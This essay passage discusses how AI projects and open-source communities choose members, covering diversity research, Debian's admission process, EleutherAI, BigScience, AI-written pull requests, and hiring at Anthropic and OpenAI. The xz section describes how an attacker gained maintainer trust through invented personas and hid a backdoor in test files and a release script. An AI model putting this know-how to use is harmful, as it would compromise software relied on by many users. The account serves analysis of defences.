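A plausible explanation is that people trust the judgement of those who resemble them, and so copy bad prices they would otherwise question. If so, team members who share a philosophy might also scrutinise each other's reasoning less. But the experiment varied ethnicity, not beliefs, and trading is very different from reviewing an AI design.

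An AI project could admit a single dissenter and still never hear what she knows, even if the group talks things over. *Making better decisions in groups* describes a well-established finding that discussions dwell on what everybody already knows and neglect facts that only a few members hold. For instance, a panel awarding research grants may spend its time on an applicant's track record, which every member can judge, while the one expert in the applicant's method says little.

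Studies of real teams give much weaker support. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) pooled 2,638 results from 615 reports. The average correlation between a team's diversity and its performance was 0.024, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so diversity accounts for less than a thousandth of the variation in performance. The correlation was somewhat higher for research and development teams, at 0.058, and for creative work. Differences in personal values, the kind of diversity most relevant to value commitments, had no significant link with performance.

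An earlier meta-analysis by Triana and colleagues, summarised by Wallrich and colleagues, may explain why the average is so close to zero. Teams whose members differed in personality, values or culture had more conflict (a correlation of 0.14) and worked together slightly less well (−0.13), yet performed about the same. Perhaps disagreement also had benefits that offset the friction.

The results that Wallrich and colleagues pooled varied widely around these averages, and diversity went with noticeably better performance in some teams and noticeably worse in others. Nearly half of the studies were of management teams, and the usual measures of "cognitive" diversity were people's degrees and levels of education. Performance often meant profits or a supervisor's rating. A team could score well on both for years while missing the one error that an AI safety project most needs to find, so the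 studies provide little evidence about whether diversity helps a team find such errors. They do count against the claims that diverse teams are generally much better and that shared values make a team more effective.

A recent study seemed to provide more direct evidence that people who share a conviction make the same technical choices without noticing. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) looked at 158 researchers in 71 teams, who had all received the same data and been asked whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. The researchers had first stated their own views on immigration policy. Teams in favour of immigration found more positive effects than teams against it. An earlier version, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, also reported that other participants gave lower marks to the methods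 of teams with strong views.

The finding did not hold up when Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reanalysed the data in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*. They found a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 results from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. Once they corrected it, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. The original study therefore can't show that shared convictions bias technical work. The reanalysis is better evidence for Goertzel and Pitt, since two people outside the project found the mistake by checking the work.

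A fair reply is that a project that wants agreement about its aims can still recruit people with different training. *The Double-Edged Sword of Diversity* (2023), a study of software teams, cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies that found no significant benefit from differences in age, gender or culture but a moderate benefit from differences in members' roles. A physicist, a security engineer and a psychologist who all fear dangerous AI may catch more of each other's mistakes than three programmers who disagree about the danger.

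A project also should not lower its standards of skill to get more variety. In *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, Luan, Katsikopoulos and Reimer (2012) simulated groups of decision-makers and varied how they searched for information, how much they had learned and how many errors their information contained. Changes that made individuals less accurate also made the group more diverse. People who make different mistakes add variety, but a group still needs some members who are right.

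### Where rejected applicants go

An applicant rejected by a careful project will probably find an employer with lower standards if she still wants to work on AI, and that employer may also be faster. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that the institute had to perfect a theory and then build a safe AGI before anyone else built an unsafe one. A team ready to use various imperfect shortcuts would have a decisive advantage. By this argument, strict conditions slow the careful project and send some of its best applicants to its competitors.

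The institute's experience fits the claim that strict conditions make recruiting harder. In an online discussion, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, one participant named recruitment and secrecy as the big obstacles to the institute's research on Friendly AI. Another replied that Yudkowsky's years of blogging, partly meant to find researchers, had apparently not brought in a single full-time one. It is much less clear that the people the institute put off made anyone else's AI more dangerous.

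When a strict project rejects an applicant and she joins a rival, the effect on the rival depends on whom it would have hired otherwise. If a large company has fifty equally good applicants for the post, hiring her changes almost nothing. She makes a difference if she is exceptionally able, so a strict project should think hardest before refusing someone like that. The reason for the rejection also matters. If she is careless, she might do more harm inside the one team that had a chance of getting things right than at a company where many people are already careless. If she is careful and merely disagrees with the project's philosophy, she may make the rival a little safer, but the project has lost a good colleague for no good reason.

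A strict project can also avoid some of these losses by offering people less sensitive work instead of rejecting them. The institute's visiting fellows did not have to meet the standards for its future programmers. This work keeps talented people nearby and gives the project time to learn whether its doubts were justified.

### What if the philosophy is wrong?

The best example for this argument comes from Yudkowsky's own career. In his 2004 message to Corwin, he recalled once believing, mistakenly, that superintelligent machines would inevitably be benevolent. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how, in late 2002, he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw his error. A project that required assent to his earlier belief would have hired people who thought a Friendly AI needed no special effort and turned away anyone worried enough to argue.

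The general argument against strict conditions is that any theory about advanced AI may contain a serious mistake, and that people who reject the theory are the most likely to find it. A project that admits only people who accept the theory excludes these critics, so the mistake goes uncorrected.

Some critics may not speak up. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, wrote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that the institute's central argument had seemed to him from the start to skip important steps and rest on major unjustified assumptions. For a long time, he thought he could easily be misunderstanding it. He was an experienced evaluator with no job at stake, whereas an applicant who hopes to join the project has more reason to keep her doubts to herself. If the test rewards agreement, she will get better marks for doing so.

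Defenders of value commitments can point out that Yudkowsky changed his mind, and that Karnofsky published his criticism without working for the institute. But critics outside a project can only correct what they can see, so if the project keeps its designs secret, as the institute wanted to, most of the useful criticism has to come from members.

A better defence of strict conditions is that some disagreements should disqualify people. No hospital would hire a surgeon who rejects the germ theory of disease, however much it values debate. But doctors have tested germ theory for well over a century, while Yudkowsky reversed his view of Friendly AI within about five years. A project could fairly require applicants to accept that software has bugs, or that a model can behave differently in use than in testing. It has much weaker grounds for requiring belief in a particular account of how superintelligence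 will arise.

### What kind of project makes strictness worthwhile?

People could accept all these arguments and still disagree because they have different kinds of work in mind. For example, someone who contributes to free software for graphing training runs needs to understand only her own function. If she makes a mistake, the software may draw a misleading graph, but anyone can find the error by running the code on known data. The group that writes the software therefore has no good reason to ask what she thinks about the future of humanity.

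Yudkowsky's seed AI is the opposite case. Every part affects the rest, one person's error could be permanent, and a test that revealed the error might come too late. If this description is accurate, most of the case for strict conditions follows. Corwin and Wilson were in effect arguing about whether every part does affect the rest. Goertzel and Pitt wanted the early stages of self-improvement to happen slowly and with many people involved, which was in effect an attempt to make sure that one person's error could be found in time and corrected.

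Most posts at a frontier company fall between these cases, so a single standard for all of them makes little sense. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who thought safety depended on an AI's values, wanted the people who teach young AIs to be well adjusted and to pass the kind of screening used for those who control major weapons (quoted in Schoon, 2003, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*). The modern equivalent might be the people who decide which behaviour to reward in training. A mistake there affects the whole model, and a reviewer may not recognise it as a mistake.

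The most important factor is probably whether somebody can check the work without relying on its author. A good check reduces the harm one person can do and catches some of the mistakes people make because they don't understand other parts of the project. But reviewing an engineer's code won't reveal that she has copied the model's weights onto a memory stick. A project whose checks reliably catch honest mistakes can still admit people whose judgement is in doubt.

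A project has the best reasons to choose its members carefully when checks are weak. But it also relies more heavily on them then to notice each other's errors, so this is when having members who all agree is riskiest.

### Understanding without agreement

An understanding test doesn't have to exclude critics, because an informed critic can pass it. In a 2004 essay on what a Friendly AI should want, Yudkowsky compared describing the aim to explaining why you want to fly to London, and describing the theory of how to achieve it to explaining how a Boeing 747 works. He wrote that the aim is the easiest part to explain and attracts nearly all the attention. A value commitment mostly shows that an applicant shares the aim, but someone doing the technical work needs to understand how to achieve it.

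Understanding helps prevent mistakes that come from ignorance, and requiring agreement as well adds no further protection against them. The engineer who rewarded confident answers needed to know how grading affects honesty, and her sincere wish for safe AI would not have helped. Yudkowsky's 2001 argument about interfaces also supports requiring only understanding, since he asked for deep understanding from the team and did not mention agreement.

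To prevent drift, a person has to understand the theory well enough to see that four weeks of testing is too short, and she has to care enough to say so. Two critics who would get the same marks on a test of the theory can differ in how much they care. One thinks that advanced AI is dangerous and that the project's plan for controlling it is flawed. She has every reason to object to shortened tests, and she may notice problems that people who believe in the plan miss. The other understands the plan perfectly but thinks the danger is imaginary, so he will see little harm in skipping tests when a deadline is close.

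Requiring a value commitment would exclude both critics, although the project has reason to worry only about the second. The project could tell them apart by asking what they think could go wrong and what they would do about it, without asking whether they accept its theory. The second critic might lie, but he could lie about a value commitment just as easily.

Members' understanding helps least with protecting secrets, because someone who knows the whole design is more useful to a rival than someone who has only signed a statement of aims. A member who believes that a careless project could kill everyone, herself included, has a selfish reason not to help one, which may restrain her. A sceptic who understands the design lacks that reason, but limits on access work whether or not a member accepts the danger.

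In most other cases, a project can ask people to promise certain conduct without asking them to hold certain beliefs. It might require everyone to follow the testing rules, report known faults and keep certain information private. A pilot who thinks a checklist is excessive can still complete it before every flight, and her airline can check the records to see whether she did. The airline couldn't check her opinion of the checklist in the same way, and asking for it would mainly encourage pilots to praise the checklist.

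A promise about conduct gives the least protection where nobody would know if a member broke it. The project still has to judge whether the few people who can override its controls, or whose work is too secret for outsiders to review, are honest and careful when no one is watching. Their agreement with the project's philosophy is poor evidence of that, because dishonest people can hold the same philosophy.

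## How do open and volunteer projects decide whom to admit?

Joining an open project can mean permission to read the code and discussions, to propose changes, to approve them, or to release a new version to the public. Most open projects are relaxed about reading and proposing but much stricter about approving and releasing, because someone who can release a version can put a fault on every user's computer. Someone who can only propose changes will do little harm if a careful person reads them first, so a project can accept a stranger's help without trusting her very much.

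### EleutherAI's open chat server

In July 2020, a group of volunteers calling itself EleutherAI set out to make a public equivalent of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had kept private. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, explain that the whole organisation was a server on Discord, a chat service. Anyone could join, and there was no formal membership. Newcomers could read everything, including the planning of new models, except for a few channels for administrators and moderators.

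At EleutherAI, members could take on responsibility without being assigned it. A member with an idea usually ran the first experiments alone, then recruited volunteers from the chat. Once the plan was clear, they could ask for time on the group's shared computers. Phang and colleagues had seen people with little computer science background and no research experience become core contributors or lead projects within weeks. One of the group's models, GPT-NeoX-20B, was the largest public English language model when it was released.

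This tested ability without a formal test, since volunteers tended to join projects that were making progress. It screened less well for reliability. Some volunteers lost interest, and others delivered their work late or never. Outsiders could also take an idea from the chat and publish it first, a risk the group decided to accept.

Openness made it harder to contain dangerous information. The group thought carefully before releasing a finished model, but it could not scrutinize every conversation as closely, so it relied on community norms. Its members had discussed how to keep advanced AI safe since the group began, and they built a public model partly to stop the dangers of such models from being hidden from the public. Yudkowsky had a similar worry but had reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

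### BigScience's ethical charter

Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models, coordinated a larger and more formal collaboration called BigScience in 2021 and 2022. Its main product was BLOOM, a multilingual language model. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, reports that more than 1,200 people registered and received access to the project's communication channels. Participants could join several of the 30 working groups, each of which had its own chairs. Outsiders had less access than at EleutherAI because BigScience held its discussions in an invitation-only workspace on Slack, a workplace chat service.

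The project had stated its values before most of these people arrived. According to *BigScience* (2022), its request for time on a French public supercomputer emphasised openness, inclusion and responsibility. A working group later drafted an ethical charter by consensus, based on values like these. *Stronger Together* (2023) adds that the drafters included a section on the charter's legitimacy and limits, which allowed for people questioning its values.

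People joined by registering, and the project used the charter to guide its choices, so the charter seems to have influenced decisions more than admissions. Stating the values early may still have affected who joined, since a researcher who thought openness was reckless had little reason to register.

The charter placed firmer demands on people who used the model. BigScience released BLOOM under a Responsible AI License, which lets anyone download the model but forbids certain harmful uses. The licence turned the charter's values into terms, and a "model card" described the model's abilities and limits. BigScience had in effect asked users instead of builders for a commitment, which is hard to enforce because the project cannot see what people do with the model on their own computers.

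### Debian's philosophy test

Debian has nothing to do with AI, but it is the clearest working example of a project that examines people on its philosophy. Its volunteers maintain a free operating system based on Linux. Anyone can read the code, translate the documentation, or look after a package (a program prepared for Debian's users to install) with a member as sponsor. Becoming an official member, a Debian Developer, takes much longer:

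1. The applicant contributes first. According to Debian's *Applicant's Checklist*, she has usually been uploading packages for six months as a Debian Maintainer, a role with many of the same rights that the project introduced in August 2007.
2. She finds an advocate. Debian's *Applying to Become a Member* requires an existing developer who has worked with her over the past months to say that she can contribute successfully. Other people must also have signed her cryptographic key, which ties her uploads to her identity.
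3. A member called an Application Manager examines her on Debian's philosophy and procedures, mostly through a long exchange of emails. For example, she might have to work out whether several software licences count as free, while he raises awkward cases.
4. She shows that she can do the job. *Becoming a Debian developer*, an older account, gives the examples of adopting a package that nobody maintains and repairing a particular bug.
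5. The manager sends in a report. Under Debian's *Checklist for Application Managers*, it must include a log of everything he and the applicant discussed, and other members then judge the application.

The philosophy in step 3 includes Debian's Social Contract, which promises, among other things, that the system will stay free and that the project will not hide its problems. Applicants must both understand Debian's principles and agree with them, so the step combines a test of understanding with a value commitment. Refusing to agree ends the application, even for someone who understands the principles well.

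Asking applicants to accept Debian's principles seems more reasonable than asking recruits to accept a theory of superintelligence, because the principles are public and mostly concern what members should do. An applicant who accepts them can still argue that Debian has misjudged a licence or that its software is badly designed. The project does lose people who reject the principles, though they can still copy its public code. The complete log of an applicant's examination lets somebody else notice if the examiner has mistaken disagreement for ignorance.

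The main drawback of Debian's admission process is how long it takes. An applicant has usually spent half a year on the project before the examination starts, and the pace of the examination then depends on how quickly two volunteers answer their email. The standard of experience can also be high. One successful applicant, who writes as dankamongmen, had spent two years on Google's internal Linux team and contributed to more than a hundred open-source projects. Debian can accept a slow process because people can do useful work for it while they wait.

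### How an attacker became a maintainer of xz

A patient attacker can satisfy almost all of these conditions. In 2024, somebody using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor into xz Utils, a set of free file-compression programs included with many Linux systems. Lasse Collin had maintained the project for years as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened.

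Tan sent a first, harmless change in October 2021, and more followed. In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Tan's changes were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. Kumar and another stranger, Dennis Ens, then pressed Collin to hand the project over. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that Tan might take on a bigger role. The strangers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented both people.

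By the end of 2022, Tan could change the official code directly, without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). Tan released a version for the first time in March 2023, and two days later arranged to receive bug reports from Google's automatic testing service. In February 2024, Tan hid the backdoor in files that looked like test data, then added a script to the release package that would build it into the program. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run any command without logging in.

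Andres Freund, a programmer outside the project, discovered the backdoor on March 28, about a month after its release. By then it had reached test versions of the Linux systems Debian and Fedora. His discovery came late, but it supports Goertzel and Pitt's hope that outsiders will find flaws in open code.

Tan would have passed tests of ability and understanding, and would have made a value commitment. Tan also worked diligently for more than two years before the attack, far longer than the three-month trial Muehlhauser had proposed, and Collin would presumably have given Tan an excellent reference.

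An identity check might have done better. If Collin had looked up the strangers who were pressuring him, he would have found people with no history. But many honest volunteers use a new address to protect their privacy, so refusing everyone without a history would turn away many harmless people. Debian's rule about signed keys would have been a bigger obstacle, since people normally meet and check each other's documents before signing, though a well-funded group could still send someone with convincing papers.

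Checks on the work had a better chance of stopping the xz attack than checks on the contributor. The malicious script was in the release package but not in the public code, so a system that built the program directly from the public code would have left it out. Arch Linux switched to doing this on the day Freund raised the alarm. Comparing the package with the code might not have been enough, because release packages often contain extra files for legitimate reasons. A second reviewer would also have struggled with the test files, which were as unreadable as a model's weights. An unrelated change nearly defeated the attack. In late February, a programmer had proposed removing the link through which xz reached the login program, to reduce one piece of software's dependencies.

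If xz had required two people to approve each release, Tan would have had to deceive or recruit someone else. But xz had only one other maintainer, and he was exhausted. When a project has so few people, an offer of help is very valuable, so B in the earlier formula is large, and nobody has time to estimate p.

### When a model wrote the code

Until recently, a proposed change was some evidence of the contributor's ability, because they had to read the code, find the problem and write a solution. People who could not do this rarely submitted anything. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, have removed most of that effort.

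Hugging Face maintains Transformers, a widely used library for running AI models. Its *Extracting Signal from the Noise* (2026) estimates that AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) rose from about 44 a month in the third quarter of 2025 to 167 in April 2026. One request for a routine tidying job drew 39 nearly identical pull requests from 39 people. Most senders meant well, but many could not tell whether their AI agent's work was correct.

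Few projects have banned AI-written code. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies, mostly from very popular projects, and found that 83.3% permitted or encouraged such code and 14.9% forbade it. The conditions mostly concerned the person submitting the code. In 67.3% of the policies, submitters had to be closely involved, for instance by reviewing and testing the code, and in 48.8% they had to disclose that they had used AI.

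The rules of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, test almost only whether contributors understand their code. Its *AGENTS.md* allows AI-written code only if contributors can explain it to a reviewer and debug it without AI help. They must also write their own replies to reviewers and be willing to maintain the code. Under *CONTRIBUTING.md* (2025), anyone may propose a change, the people responsible for that part of the code approve it, and only maintainers can merge it into the official version.

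The reasoning is that maintainers have AI tools too. If our programmer pastes a bug report into an agent and submits the result, she adds nothing they could not have got themselves. Hugging Face's *Contribute to Transformers* calls such a person a "middleman" and, for now, asks first-time contributors not to use agents to write pull requests. Experienced contributors may use them if they review every changed line.

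When a model writes the code, these rules test whether the contributor understands it and will take responsibility for it, instead of whether she can write it. Her agent's fix might be correct today but fail in six months, when somebody changes another part of the program. The maintainers will then want to ask a person why the fix worked, and she cannot help them if she never understood it.

PyTorch, the software in which researchers build many AI models, follows the same principle. Its playbook for AI coding (PyTorch, 2026) makes a person responsible for every line of code and confines unreviewed AI code to separate experimental projects. The team plans to let an automatic system approve low-risk changes, but only from maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files. A newcomer who submitted identical code would still need a human reviewer.

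It is hard to test contributors' understanding online because they can give the reviewer's question to a model and send back its answer. As models improve, a good explanation becomes weaker evidence that the contributor understands the work. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Andrew Lamb (2026), who helps maintain the data software Apache DataFusion, complains that his comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes. A live conversation would be a better test, but few volunteers have time to interview everyone who submits a bug fix.

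Disclosure rules depend on honesty, and there is some evidence that people ignore them. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had labelled as "slop", or low-quality AI output. Only 13.9% disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. The sample included only pull requests labelled as slop, so the figures may not apply to people who use AI carefully.

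### Testing the code instead

Some projects have found it easier to test contributed code than to vet the people who send it. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, spend no time on a pull request until it has passed about 200 automatic checks. Chiang (2026) reports in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that curl's author said pull requests had not been a problem. Bug reports, which those checks do not cover, did cause problems. The share of reports that turned out to be real security flaws fell from over 15% in earlier years to below 5% from 2025, and in January 2026 curl stopped paying for bug reports.

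AutoGPT, a project that builds AI agents, has a form that leads contributors' agents to run the program and test their changes. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, AutoGPT's maintainers now almost never receive changes that don't work. They do receive working changes that don't fit their plans, and automatic tests can't decide what those plans should be.

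Passing tests can also mean very little. As an experiment, Hugging Face used agents to merge hundreds of AI-written changes into a copy of Transformers, then ran three small models on three standard benchmarks. Every score was unchanged, but Hugging Face acknowledges that the changes may have touched only code that the benchmarks never used. A backdoor like the one in xz, which waits for a secret command, would also have passed.

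PyTorch is willing to consider accepting AI-written code that nobody has read if a program that people have read can verify each of its results. For example, a short program can confirm that a sorted list is in order and has lost no items, however strange the code that sorted it. The author's character would hardly matter in such cases, but the results of most software are harder to verify.

### Vouching for newcomers

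Other projects have gone back to judging people. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, uses a system called Vouch, which lets newcomers contribute only after someone the project trusts has vouched for them. Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone who hasn't been vouched for, and even people who had contributed before the system began had to apply. The project puts people who repeatedly send poor work on a public list of "denounced" users.

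Projects can share these lists, so that when one project trusts a person, others automatically do too. This saves work and lets good contributors move easily between projects, but it also spreads mistakes. Collin would surely have vouched for Tan, and projects sharing his list would then have trusted Tan too. Likewise, a student whom one irritable maintainer denounced could be shut out of projects that had never seen her work.

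GitHub, where most of these projects keep their code, offers a milder option. Since June 2026, projects have been able to limit how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes a maintainer who says this has made him want to review pull requests again. In October, GitHub added automatic exemptions for accounts above a certain age or with enough accepted changes, and Tan would easily have qualified for one. Chiang argues that such limits reduce the volume of bad submissions but do nothing about trust, since attackers mostly come in through accounts that a project already trusts.

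The limits can also keep out people a project will need later. Hugging Face considered blocking new accounts but decided against it, because everyone has to make a first contribution somewhere. Lamb used to give newcomers priority, partly as an investment in the community, but now plans to focus on people who use the software. His choice is understandable, but today's newcomers are the most likely source of future reviewers. A project that stops training them could end up like xz, which had one tired maintainer and a single stranger offering to help.

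## What do frontier companies ask of applicants today?

Unlike the xz project, frontier companies have far more applicants than jobs. Sarah Warkov, who recruits for OpenAI's robotics group, said in *Careers at The Frontier* (2025), a recorded talk with two OpenAI recruiters, that she reviews over 1,000 applicants a month. The company usually loses little by rejecting one of them, so it can ask for more than skill.

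Anthropic and OpenAI want people who care about their missions. Scale AI, which supplies training data to other AI companies, has announced that it hires on merit. The companies often publish only vague descriptions of their hiring. Most of the detail comes from applicants and former employees, who usually want to stay anonymous, and from firms that sell interview coaching.

### What Anthropic tells applicants

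Anthropic lists seven values on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. One of them, "Put the mission first", makes the mission the final basis for the company's decisions. Another is to keep in mind both AI's unprecedented risks and its unprecedented benefits, which would be hard for someone who thinks the risks are imaginary. Others, such as choosing the simplest solution that works, could come from almost any employer.

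According to the page, Anthropic asks less of applicants than of staff. For non-technical roles, it wants "a genuine interest in the mission", a weaker condition than agreement with it. Technical applicants can expect questions about their experience and motivation. About half the technical staff had no machine learning experience before joining, so the company also recruits from outside the field.

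Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, leaves the mission out of his own list of what he looks for in applicants. *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes him as wanting generalists, people with little ego, and "empiricists" who will drop a brilliant idea when a customer shows them it is wrong. These empiricists sound like the recruit Wei Dai wanted for the Singularity Institute, who would suspect every idea of having flaws. But Cherny was talking about products, and someone who readily gives up a product idea may still cling to a theory of AI risk.

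Anthropic gives rejected applicants no feedback, so they won't learn from the company whether they failed because of their code or their values. It normally asks them to wait 12 months before reapplying, though they can reapply sooner if their experience or skills have materially changed.

### The culture interview

Every candidate at Anthropic also takes a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task, according to Axios' *Scoop*, published in August 2026. One anonymous applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered more general questions about choosing safety over revenue. The questions probably vary because, according to a former employee, the company suggests questions to its interviewers but does not fully script them. Candidates also have to describe a moral quandary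 they have faced and how they handled it.

The question about the stock concerns a situation Anthropic might actually face. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in November 2026 that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that the company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Employees who stood to lose a fortune could make stopping much harder, so Anthropic has good reason to find out beforehand who would resist.

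Asking applicants how they would feel if the company's stock went to zero is a poor way to find out whether they would support a decision to stop. One applicant wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy if that happened, and that they wanted to do good while building a lasting business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer", though it is not clear whether the applicant got the job. Someone could be miserable about losing her savings and still support the decision, or promise to take the loss calmly and then fight the decision. Interviewers would learn more by asking applicants what they would do, and when they have given up something valuable on principle.

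Accounts differ on how old the question is. Two former employees told Axios that the question had not previously been part of the process, while posts on Blind suggest that candidates were hearing it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, said in a video from about 2024 that the company had held a culture interview "since day one". These accounts may all be right, since the question could have been added to an existing interview.

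Money is a plausible reason for adding this one. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in May 2025, and it was worth over $1.3 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. At the offer price, Fore reports, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, and an estimated 598 employees who were not founders each had over $100 million. New hires cannot expect the same gains, but the prospect of wealth will attract people who have no interest in the mission. The Singularity Institute's low pay put such people off without anyone having to ask about their motives, but Anthropic has to ask. An unnamed source told Axios that Dario Amodei himself has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

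Anthropic seems to give this interview unusual weight. At most firms, a behavioural interview checks that the candidate has basic social skills and can work with others. *The Cult of Anthropic*, published by The Information, reports that people who had been through Anthropic's interview said it counted for more and focused on ethics. A recruiter told one engineer that only a small percentage of applicants got through it unscathed. The engineer also said that recruiters ask many candidates' former colleagues and friends about the candidate's character. Friends may have seen how the candidate behaves when nothing is at stake, which an interviewer can't, but they also usually want the candidate to get the job.

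### Paying to sound sincere

Some candidates spend thousands of dollars on private coaching or on mock interviews with engineers from leading AI companies, according to a Bloomberg report that Axios summarises. Aline Lerner, who founded a coaching firm, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if it raises your salary by $200,000. Coaching that costs $4,000 would, on average, pay for itself within a year if it improved the chance of such a raise by two percentage points.

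Lerner's firm also publishes a free guide, *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions*, based on conversations with Anthropic engineers in 2026. It is more detailed than anything on Anthropic's careers page. But the firm sells coaching for these interviews and so has an interest in making them sound hard. A software engineer can expect roughly the following:

1. A recruiter speaks to her for 30 minutes and asks why she wants to join Anthropic in particular. Some strong engineers fail here because they have not read about the company.
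2. She completes a coding challenge of 60 to 90 minutes, unless a referral lets her skip it.
3. She has four to five hours of further interviews, typically one with the hiring manager, two on coding, one on designing a system and one on the company's values.
4. The interviewers try to agree on a decision. If they can't, the hiring manager has the final say.

Anthropic also asks her referees how she handled conflict and ethical friction at work.

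The values interview lasts an hour, about a sixth of the total, yet Anthropic's recruiters told the firm that most candidates fail there. Several candidates compared it to a therapy session. The interviewers ask about times when the candidate's values came under pressure or when she changed a strong belief, and they keep returning to how she felt. They have non-technical jobs, so they would struggle to judge her explanation of how a model might deceive its testers. The interview therefore mostly vets character and can test understanding only lightly.

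The guide advises candidates to be sceptical and claims that thoughtful disagreement is received better than agreement. But it also describes the interview as a search for people who have "internalized Anthropic's worldview", and warns that candidates who cannot explain why putting safety first matters tend not to pass. If both are accurate, a candidate may dispute Anthropic's conclusions as long as she shares its concern about safety. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but doubts the company's plan for controlling it would probably pass, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would probably fail. That distinction is sensible, provided that interviewers can tell the two apart.

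Coaching makes it harder to tell genuine answers from rehearsed ones. According to the guide, a rehearsed answer tends to be complete, well organised and emotionally flat, while a genuine one may start in the wrong place, correct itself and admit uncertainty. But candidates who read the guide can rehearse those traits too. The firm also offers private sessions with Anthropic engineers, so some coaches may work for the company assessing the candidates. The candidates who care most about the salary have the most reason to pay for coaching, and Anthropic's question about the stock is meant to reveal that motive.

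Anthropic can now learn less about applicants from their written applications. In 2025 its form asked for 200 to 400 words on "Why Anthropic?", and the company told applicants it wanted to judge how well they communicated without AI, as Fortune reported. It has since relaxed its rules. In *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, Anthropic encourages applicants to use Claude to strengthen their applications and prepare for interviews, though it wants to read about their real experience. It still forbids AI in live interviews unless it says otherwise. Open-source maintainers face the same problem when contributors answer their questions with a model's words, but a company with thousands of staff can assign someone to interview applicants.

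Applicants can also set conditions for companies. Dario Amodei wrote that many people have joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Fore quotes him as saying in 2024 that after another company hears this five times, it gets sick of it and soon has a team doing the same thing. This can only work if the people whom several companies want to hire care about safety, which gives Anthropic another reason to look for such people. However, Amodei is the only source for the claim that rivals respond, and new employees who joined for the money may prefer to give him a more flattering reason.

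### OpenAI's emphasis on its mission

OpenAI's criteria sound similar, but applicants appear to face less questioning about them, as no stage described in its *Interview guide* is set aside for values. The guide, which had the same wording in July 2026 as in 2023, invites people who are "passionate about collaboratively building safe AGI for all of humanity". It lists "alignment with our mission and values" alongside collaboration, clear communication and openness to feedback. A recruiter or hiring manager first talks to the candidate about her work, motivations and goals. She then takes one or more skills tests. Next, four to six people interview her for a total of four to six hours, focusing on her area of expertise. The recruiter may ask for references at the end.

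Applicants can still expect to explain why they want the job. In *How to Stand Out to OpenAI Recruiters* (2025), OpenAI tells them to prepare a thoughtful answer to "Why OpenAI?" and suggests practising key questions with ChatGPT's voice mode. Its interview guide recommends reading the OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles.

The two recruiters in the 2025 talk described a stronger condition. Warkov said OpenAI wants people to be concerned about the safety of what it is building, and called this "a huge thing" recruiters look for. Her colleague Red Avila said the company's success depends on whether everyone understands the mission, feels a connection to it and believes in it. A critic could understand the mission, but believing in it is a value commitment.

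Their sample questions were much gentler. Warkov usually asks candidates what interested them in OpenAI, how AI affects their lives and when they last had to learn something quickly. Avila might ask them to imagine that the job isn't working out after six months and explain why. These questions are good for finding out whether somebody will enjoy the job, but a candidate could answer all of them well without ever having thought about how AI might go wrong.

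Avila also said that nobody can fake a genuine passion. The market for coaching suggests that many applicants think they can at least learn to seem more passionate. Exponent, another interview-preparation firm, relays reports from OpenAI candidates that interviewers care intensely about the mission and like people who connect their work to it. A candidate who reads this will naturally mention the mission more often.

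Warkov looks for able people in the results of Rubik's Cube competitions, because many of the winners are clever. This method recalls the Singularity Institute's interest in olympiad medals. She does not reject candidates who have never solved a cube.

One of OpenAI's *Core values* is a technical belief. Under the heading "Scale", the company says it believes that scale "is magic", in everything from its models to its ambitions, and tells staff to scale things up when in doubt. This has been a useful belief for an AI company, because larger models have worked extremely well. But a researcher who suspects that the next increase in scale will be dangerous would have to argue against one of her employer's values, even though she might be the person best placed to notice the problem. There is no evidence that OpenAI rejects applicants who doubt this belief.

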